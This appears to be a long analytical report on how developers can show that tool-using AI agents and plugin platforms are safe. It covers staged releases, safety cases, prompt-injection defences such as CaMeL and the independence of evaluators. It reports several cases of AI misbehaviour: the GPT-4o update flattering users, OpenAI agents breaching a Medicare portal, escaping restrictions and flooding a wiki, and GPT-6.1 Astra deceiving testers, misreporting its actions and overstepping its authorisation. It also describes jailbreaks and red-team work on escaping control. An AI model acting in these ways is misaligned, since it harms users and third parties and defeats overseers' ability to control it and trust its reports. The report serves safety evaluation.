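It is also hard to tell how much the pilot contributed. Anthropic says it trains against attacks found through real-world monitoring, as well as those from automated attackers and outside red-teamers. In its announcements, it doesn't report how many attacks on real users it found or how often Claude failed in their sessions. The evidence it published for widening access comes from attack tests, and outsiders can't check whether those tests predicted what happened to users.

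At general release, Claude also gained the ability to act without asking for approval each time, with an automated classifier checking each action against the user's request. The earlier trial, in which people approved risky actions themselves, is weak evidence about how well that classifier works.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The case did not involve tools, but it shows how a faulty product can do well in a user trial. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. Ynetnews' *'We messed up'* reports that when a user said they had stopped taking medication in favour of a spiritual journey, ChatGPT replied that it was proud.

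According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. The small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update on the basis of the offline and A/B results.

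More trial users would not have solved the problem. OpenAI measured signals such as thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so a larger trial would have shown more precisely that they liked the update. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the same preference for agreeable answers could influence both the model and the trial meant to check it. A tool-using chatbot could likewise pass a trial if users rate it highly for finishing jobs quickly and never find out that it skipped a check.

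OpenAI had also tested many of the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that together they caused the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even in a few days the update had time to reach a great many of them.

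OpenAI afterwards promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. Volunteers who know they are testing may report things that a rating button can't capture.

### How long failures go unnoticed

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but if a chatbot forwards a confidential email and reports that all went well, both the user and the developer may miss the mistake.

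An incident in Australia shows how long such a failure can stay hidden. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, by getting round a block on some of the information it had requested. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's researchers had set the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation of its capabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* confirms that the model was unreleased.

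The agent reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its agents' behaviour following the attack on Hugging Face. It notified the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's systems had not detected the intrusion. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email,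 according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

A 54-day delay between a failure and the developer learning of it would badly weaken a staged release. Suppose each stage lasts 30 days and is ten times larger than the last, and the current stage has one failure a day. The developer would see no failures during that stage and would move on to the next. By the time the developer learned of the first failure, the next stage would have been running for 24 days with ten failures a day, and about 270 failures would have occurred across the two stages.

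OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most capable models and on its largest training runs, and had not monitored every test and training run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the whole session.

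OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, its teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The target doesn't cover activity that the detectors miss. But reporting appears to have become much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI notified the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

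Searching old records is slower and more expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated processors, costing more than $500,000 a day, and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. The review of its tests goes back to November 2025.

Developers can also know about a failure long before the public does. In June, OpenAI's agents began writing to a dormant wiki for German software developers, eventually leaving about 17,000 posts. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI addresses visited the site. The outside researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably learned of it and shut the agents down. After the researchers published their findings in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's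 *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Anyone relying on public information to judge the agents' record over the summer would have missed this episode.

Privacy rules limit monitoring of public use more than monitoring of tests. In Anthropic's study of agents, Claude classified the sessions, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data to check its classifications. When other companies build software on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but can't reliably join them into sessions, so it would have trouble detecting a sequence like the split token, in which each step looks acceptable. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place.

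Closer monitoring reduces users' privacy. The automatic check in the Chrome extension has access to the latest screenshot of the user's browser, and Anthropic can keep a copy. Even a complete record of the session does not show harm that happens inside a plugin, such as the copies of emails that postmark-mcp secretly sent to its developer.

### The public as test subjects

A limited release uses members of the public to find a product's faults, and they may not have agreed to this. The Chrome testers had joined a waitlist and received warnings, but GPT-4o's users had not. OpenAI did not announce that update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users' data can also be used in ways they did not agree to. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports at least 53 cases in which an agent uploaded an image from a ChatGPT user's activity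 to an outside website. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but not to have their images uploaded elsewhere.

Many of the people at risk aren't users. When a volunteer connects an inbox to an experimental chatbot, it can read emails from friends and colleagues who never agreed to that. The people who ran the German wiki hadn't signed up to test OpenAI's agents, but its moderators had to delete the agents' pages.

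Defenders of gradual release reply that every release exposes the public to failures that tests missed, and a small one exposes fewer people. A developer who goes straight to a full launch would discover the same failures, but only after they had done more harm. Anthropic also argued that learning how to protect browser agents was urgent because other companies' agents were already appearing.

This is a strong argument against launching to everyone at once, but a weaker one against waiting for better safeguards or releasing the chatbot without its most dangerous permissions. The point about competitors is weaker still, because every company can make it about the others. A limited release seems easiest to defend when volunteers understand the risks, the risks fall mainly on them, and the developer promptly tells anyone else who is harmed.

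### Harms that rule out a trial

Developers can use the bound of 30 failures to check whether a limited release is a suitable test. Thirty mistaken restaurant bookings would be acceptable for the sake of learning how a chatbot fails, but 30 emptied bank accounts or leaked medical files would not, and even one case of serious help with a biological weapon would be too many. For harms this serious, the developer needs good evidence of safety before anyone outside gets access, or has to remove the ability that makes the harm possible.

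In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly says that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging problems, while known risks of severe harm need extensive testing before launch. In August 2026, the company concluded that its Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. It kept a significant number of training and evaluation runs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, because a model that capable can harm outsiders even during internal tests.

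Few actions are impossible to undo, but on a large platform even a small share adds up to many. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, Claude classed 0.8%, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Most such emails do no harm, but nobody can take back one that contains someone else's records.

Developers can make some harms reversible, which makes them safer to test for. A platform can hold each payment for a day before sending it, or keep deleted files for a month. These measures help only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A month would be too short for a failure that took as long to discover as the Medicare breach.

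## What evidence would support a claim that a plugin platform is safe

Some harms are too serious to risk in a trial, so a developer needs evidence about them before release. Bad test results are much more informative here than good ones. If a chatbot deletes a user's files without permission in a realistic test, the developer knows that this can happen. If it gets through 1,000 sessions without deleting anything, the test may have been too small or too easy, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about dangerous abilities. Developers can show that a model has such an ability by getting it to do the task. If the model fails, it may still have the ability but need better instructions, or it may be hiding what it can do.

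A failed test can be stronger evidence than a pass, and how much stronger depends on the test. Suppose half of all new models are unfit for release, and a test fails 60% of the unfit ones and 5% of the others. A fail then raises the probability that a model is unfit from 50% to 92%, while a pass lowers it only to 30%. If the test instead failed 95% of unfit models, a pass would lower it to 5%. A pass is therefore good evidence only if the developer can show that the test would have caught an unfit model, for instance by running it on models with known faults.

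### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of bad test results. It had planned to release the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

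Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the second problem in more detail. The model could press on with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing its work, so a test that scored only completed tasks would have shown an improvement. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permissions with letting it push through obstacles.

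The two faults are worse together. A user who learns that the chatbot has taken an action it shouldn't have can cancel an order or change a password, but loses that chance if the chatbot misreports what it did. The false report can also mislead a grader who reads only the final answer.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which Jain's published remarks did not identify. Without the failure rates, outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. The decline was still a good reason to delay the release, since OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and customers lost little by continuing to use it. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had matched GPT-6 Astra on every test, this would have shown only that it was no worse.

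Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. If OpenAI uses the failed evaluations to guide that training, passing them later will be weaker evidence than passing new ones.

### What goes into a safety case

Engineers in other industries write a safety case rather than relying on a list of passed tests. A safety case sets out a claim about safety, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also define it as an argument about a particular context. A developer therefore can't write one safety case for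 a chatbot in general and reuse it when the chatbot gets access to bank accounts.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must first decide which risks are acceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend lower limits on the likelihood of more serious outcomes, as in civil aviation, where a standard chart plots five levels of severity against five levels of likelihood. A plugin platform would need a far stricter limit for stolen savings than for mistaken restaurant bookings.

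"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sets out a six-step method. On a plugin platform, the developer would first define what it proposes to release: the model, the plugins, the permissions and the intended users. Next it would replace "safe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a payment that the user did not authorise. It would then justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can change a tool's definition without a new check. Finally, it would divide the platform into parts, ask whether any part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and ask whether several could cause one together. The last step should find failures like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined two software flaws with a prompt injection.

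Suppose the developer wants to show that the chatbot won't leak a company's payroll file. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument it could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't find and send the file even with no restrictions. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model is capable of this, but the platform gives it no access to the payroll folder. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer presents evidence that the model will refuse to send the file even when a hostile email tells it to. In a deference argument, the developer relies on a trustworthy AI adviser that has judged the system safe.

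Inability arguments are unlikely to remain useful for a plugin platform, because customers want a chatbot that can find and send files. Deference arguments still require evidence that the adviser is reliable. The remaining options are control and trustworthiness arguments, and the attack results so far are a strong reason to prefer control where it is available.

A safety case also needs conditions under which it lapses. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues limit each case to a stated period and recommend that auditors keep checking it and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. For a plugin platform, such evidence would include a new model, a plugin with a new kind of permission, a higher attack success rate than the developer assumed, or a gap in monitoring.

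### A worked example for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. The developer wants to show that the assistant's safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

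First, experts write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many each person gets answered over time. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it tells them so and adds time to their total, because a real ban would interrupt the test. The added time is based on how long it takes to get around a ban, which a separate team measures.

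The developer then estimates how long a novice would need to cause the harm with and without the assistant, and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant would save a novice 150 hours of work but getting past the safeguards takes 200, so the novice would do better without it. If somebody publishes a way past the safeguards that takes two hours, the novice saves 148 hours and the safety argument no longer holds.

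Testing therefore continues after release. The developer has to show that the risk will stay below the threshold for as long as it takes to fix a problem, which is one month in the example. If the estimated risk doubles every month, the developer must act by the time it reaches half the threshold. The developer's case must also account for how much harm could occur during that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

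The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the requests are typical of real misuse, that the red-teamers are more capable than the average novice, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in public use. The example is useful mainly because a developer who follows it has to state and defend each assumption. It doesn't show that any real product meets the standard.

A developer would have to change the method to assess prompt injection, because account bans don't stop an attacker who works through other people's sessions. The attacker may also want to make money, so the developer should compare the cost of finding a working attack with what the attacker would earn across all the accounts the attack reaches.

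### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases in September 2026, after several of its agents had escaped their restrictions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because AI systems grow complex in new ways as they become more capable.

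Under the proposal, as 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond, and then senior leaders review the case, each with a veto. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected training runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

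These rules alone would not support a claim that a plugin platform is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by the public. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release.

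### Objections to safety cases

The developer writes the safety case and wants to release the product, so it may look mainly for evidence that the product is safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, in which he found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer could easily make the same assumption about a chatbot after a few months without incidents.

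Haddon-Cave proposed calling the safety case a "risk case" to direct attention to possible failures. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues would have outside experts write a separate risk case, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. They say regulators should pay for this work so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding problems as into defending the product. OpenAI's dissenting report is a weaker version of this, since its author also works for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI engaged four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

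Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical software, want people writing a safety case to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and to either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. This guards against confirmation bias better than a general instruction to be critical, but it can't produce a doubt nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the lists of risks in OpenAI's guidelines. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, so that the company has more failures to learn from before any of them does harm. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out, but doubts that they would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system.

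Another objection is that safety cases often don't quantify doubt about their own arguments. Suppose a developer calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious gap, and such a gap would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 10%, the overall chance is about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible gap, and more tests of the kind already in the case would hardly reduce it.

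Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues let developers assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. These numbers can look more precise than they are, particularly when they come from expert judgement. Still, a reviewer can challenge a stated 1% more easily than the word "unlikely". It seems best to use them to find the weakest step in the argument and not to treat their product as a measurement.

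### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a deeper objection to safety cases that depend on a model's good behaviour. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers can normally vouch for a critical component only if they thoroughly understand how it behaves, and that such understanding is infeasible for machine learning. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler, conventional software. The NCSC's advice on prompt injection is to assume that an attacker controls every tool the model can use, which leads to much the same design.

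Suppose a platform's payment software refuses to send more than $50 a day from any account without the user's confirmation. An attacker who hijacks the chatbot in 1,000 accounts can then take at most $50,000 a day through unconfirmed payments, even if every injection succeeds. To support this claim, the developer has to show that the limit works and that every payment passes through it. The developer can do this by inspecting and testing a small piece of ordinary software, without predicting how a language model will respond to text that no one has written yet.

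Limits on permissions don't stop a hostile page from misusing whatever access remains. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and another that processes untrusted text but can't call tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL.

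Suppose a user asks the chatbot to find the latest invoice from a builder and pay it. CaMeL's first model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The second model reads the email and returns the details. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, the mail isn't forwarded, because the program has no such step and the second model can't add one. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before every tool call.

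The program does, however, use the account number in the email. An attacker who puts a false number there could receive the payment without adding a step to the program. A policy can require the user to confirm any payment to an account number taken from an email, but somebody has to write that policy, and the user has to notice that the number is wrong. CaMeL guarantees that the platform will enforce its policies on the flow of data, but not that those policies cover every harm.

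With its guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a platform that handles payments. The drop in task completion would be larger for open-ended work, because the first model has to plan without reading the material. For example, if a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

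Later designs make the same trade in different ways. Microsoft researchers built FIDES, which labels data by how secret and trustworthy it is and blocks tool calls that would break a policy. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler arrangements, including one in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. That arrangement strongly protects a chatbot that resets passwords, but it would be useless for web research.

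Barriers in ordinary software can have holes too. OpenAI wrote in November that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It has since disconnected its clusters for training frontier models from the live internet, and it has teams of its strongest models search for ways out. A plugin platform can't be cut off in the same way, because its purpose is to connect the chatbot to outside services. OpenAI says that system-level controls and the model's behaviour become more important as a model gains wider access. Evidence that a model stayed inside its training sandbox therefore does little to show that it is safe once the public can connect it to their email.

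### One platform in numbers

A developer can combine evidence about attacks and permissions in a single estimate. All the figures here are invented. Suppose the public starts 5 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 contains a prompt injection. Attacks succeed 1% of the time, and 10% of the successful ones reach a sensitive action, such as a payment, that needs no confirmation. The expected number of harms a day is

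5,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.05

or one every 20 days. If a new kind of attack raises the success rate from 1% to 20%, the result is one harm a day.

The developer can count the sessions from its own records, but the share of them that attackers target is harder to measure, because monitoring counts only the attacks it detects. The developer can estimate how many attacks the monitoring misses by planting test attacks. If the monitoring flags 50 real attacks a day and catches half of the planted ones, the true number is probably about 100, provided that real attacks are no harder to spot than planted ones.

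The attack success rate has to come from tests in which attackers adapt to the finished product and keep trying. To estimate the last factor, the developer needs to know how people set their permissions in public use and which actions the software allows without asking. Actions that users confirm can also do harm. Suppose half of the successful attacks lead to a confirmation prompt and users approve one in ten of these. That adds 0.025 harms a day, which brings the platform's total to about one every 13 days.

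Small errors in the formula's factors multiply together. If each of the last three factors is really three times its estimate, the platform will average 1.35 harms a day instead of one every 20 days. A developer should therefore publish a range, along with the evidence for each factor.

Correlation between the factors can make the estimate just as wrong. Suppose the chatbot can act without confirmation in one attacked session in ten, and people use this setting mostly for long tasks on unfamiliar websites. Attacks succeed 9.1% of the time in these sessions and 0.1% of the time in the others. The average success rate is still 1%, so multiplying it by the 10% of sessions without confirmation again gives one harm every 20 days. But the true rate is about one every two days, because 91% of the successful attacks occur in sessions without confirmation. To avoid this error, the developer has to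 measure the last factor among successful attacks rather than among all sessions.

The number of attacks may also depend on how often they succeed. If criminals learn that 20% of attempts succeed and send ten times as many, harms rise from one a day to ten.

Harms can also arrive in clusters. If they occur independently at an average of one every 20 days, there is only about a 5% chance of 60 days without harm, so such a period is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But the same average could come from an attack that harms 18 people in a day and happens about once a year. The chance of 60 days without harm is then about 85%, so the developer learns almost nothing from such a period.

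The formula also gives the worst case that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues ask for. If the model resists none of the attacks, the platform has five harms a day, or 150 if the repair takes a month. Better training can make this less likely but doesn't reduce the number of harms. If the developer requires confirmation for nine in ten of the sensitive actions that now go through without it, the worst case falls to 15 a month, plus any harms that users approve. This is a strong reason to spend money on permissions even when the measured attack success rate is already low.

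### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each meaning of "safe" needs its own evidence. In the table, "sufficient" evidence is enough to support a claim about a stated version of the platform over a stated period.

| Claim | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely fails in ordinary use | Enough varied, realistic sessions to bound the failure rate, graded from full records and confirmed by monitoring after release | Forecasts from past conversations; a clean limited release | One benchmark score; user ratings |
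| It withstands attackers | Enforced limits that keep the harm acceptable even if every injection succeeds, tested by attackers who know the design | Low success rates for adaptive attackers who make many attempts | Low success rates for published attacks |
| It will cause no rare catastrophe | Proof that the platform lacks the necessary access, or barriers that hold even if the model fails | A wide safety margin in tests of dangerous abilities | Clean test sessions alone; a record without incidents |
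| Its plugins deserve trust | Code that the platform holds and checks at every update, with narrow permissions | Checks of tool definitions; monitoring of running plugins; fast removal | A single review; a badge; the developer's own labels |

Few platforms could meet the standard for all four claims, and some useful products never will. A general-purpose browser agent, for instance, can't do its job without reading untrusted pages, and many users will want it to act on what it reads. Its developer can still withhold access to bank accounts and make a narrower claim, such as that the agent is safe enough for shopping with a spending limit.

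Developers publish much less than the table asks for. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and the browser agent Perplexity Comet. They found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with about 17% of entries across the whole index. Only four of the 30 agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself.

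The index covers information published by the end of 2025 and excludes tests of the underlying model, so an agent without an entry may run on a model that its developer tested thoroughly. Companies may also keep results private. But Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four responded with substantive comments. A test of the model alone does not cover the plugins, permissions and confirmation settings, which together determine how much harm a successful attack can do.

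The index also found that nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an attack that works on one of these models may threaten many products at once. A company that uses agents from three suppliers to reduce its risk may find that all three depend on the same model.

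## Who should check the claim

Developers publish few safety results for their agents, and readers can't check those results without seeing the sessions that produced them. Someone outside the company might be able to check them. Possible checkers differ in what they can see, how well they know the product, who pays them, how much time they get and whether they can stop a release.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Time | Power to stop a release |
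|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | High | None | Its own choice | Full |
| Paid outside evaluator | What the developer grants | High in a few fields | May want the next contract | Days to months | None |
| Unpaid outside evaluator | What the developer grants | High in a few fields | No fee, but needs continued access | Days to months | None |
| Government institute | Usually what the developer grants | High, especially in security | No commercial tie, but answers to politicians | Often short | None for AISI or CAISI |
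| Licensed auditor | Set by law or contract | Few specialists so far | Depends on who hires and pays | Set by law or contract | Only if the law requires approval |
| Uninvited researcher | The released product | Varies widely | High | Unlimited, after release | None, but can publish |

Developers hold the records of past conversations, can run millions of test sessions and can cancel a release themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the people who judge the results work for the company that wants to sell the product. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

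Researchers working without an invitation have found many of the known problems with plugins. Koi Security caught postmark-mcp, Johann Rehberger disclosed two flaws in ChatGPT plugins, and outside researchers found the posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. But they usually have to wait until a product is public, and they can't see its internal controls. Some tests also need the developer's help. Iqbal and colleagues did not test how often OpenAI's store caught malicious plugins, because submitting one could have harmed users. With OpenAI's cooperation, they could have submitted one that the store would never show to the public.

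Invited evaluators can see more than other outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work they do for the company. Some test a model with their own methods, some review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on problems from their own fields. Reviewing methods suits experiments that are too expensive to repeat. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it tried to find out how dangerous further training could make them. Outside reviewers recommended changes to the experiment, and OpenAI published which it adopted and why it rejected the others.

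### Four days for GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators have begun to set minimum conditions for their own work. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR helped launch an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum publishes a standard called AEF-1, and evaluators who adopt it disclose the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest.

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then got only four. That is far short of the 20 business days or more that an independent evaluation often needs, according to AEF-1.

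Suppose a team takes ten business days on average to find a particular flaw, and has the same chance of finding it on each day of looking. The chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 33% for four days and 86% for 20 days. Failing to find the flaw in four days would therefore be weak evidence that it is absent.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms. Testing a plugin platform should take longer than testing a model alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

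Time also matters because developers keep changing the product while outsiders test it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that AISI could not properly test whether the final version's safeguards worked.

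OpenAI said its outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That is good evidence that the known attacks no longer worked, but weaker evidence about new ones. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, but it objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

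In its first six hours of testing, AISI found a serious weakness while OpenAI could still fix it. That was useful, but it did not establish that the released version was safe.

### Contracts and conflicts of interest

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to publish. In 2025, OpenAI said that its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Contract excerpts it released define the outputs of unreleased models, and any work evaluators produce using them, as confidential. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models. Some decline, and OpenAI says the compensation never depends on the results.

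Such a rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still soften a report to get the next contract. Unpaid evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they need developers' help to test unreleased models. METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that working with unreleased models and using AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR otherwise takes no payment from these companies or their employees.

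METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs a person's skills against possible bias. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. These disclosures let readers take the conflicts into account, though the conflicts remain.

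Accenture has a more ordinary commercial conflict. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools. If an Accenture evaluator found that Claude was unsafe for business use, that could hurt Accenture's other work. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not address the conflict.

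Financial auditing has had the same problem. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would bar Accenture from one of its two roles, but it would also shrink a field that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimates at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety as well as AI, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with those they assess.

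### Working inside the developer

Most outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm while the developer's staff are using it, long before its release. Many risks depend on procedures, for example on whether monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that the attack on Hugging Face arose much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

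Embedded evaluators can examine procedures as well as the model. Before the Accenture deal, METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk that agents used inside these companies might escape their control. As part of it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic. He had to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a copy of the model outside the company's control without anyone noticing.

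The report also handled secrecy well. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise, so readers who can't see the missing material at least know whether METR thought it mattered.

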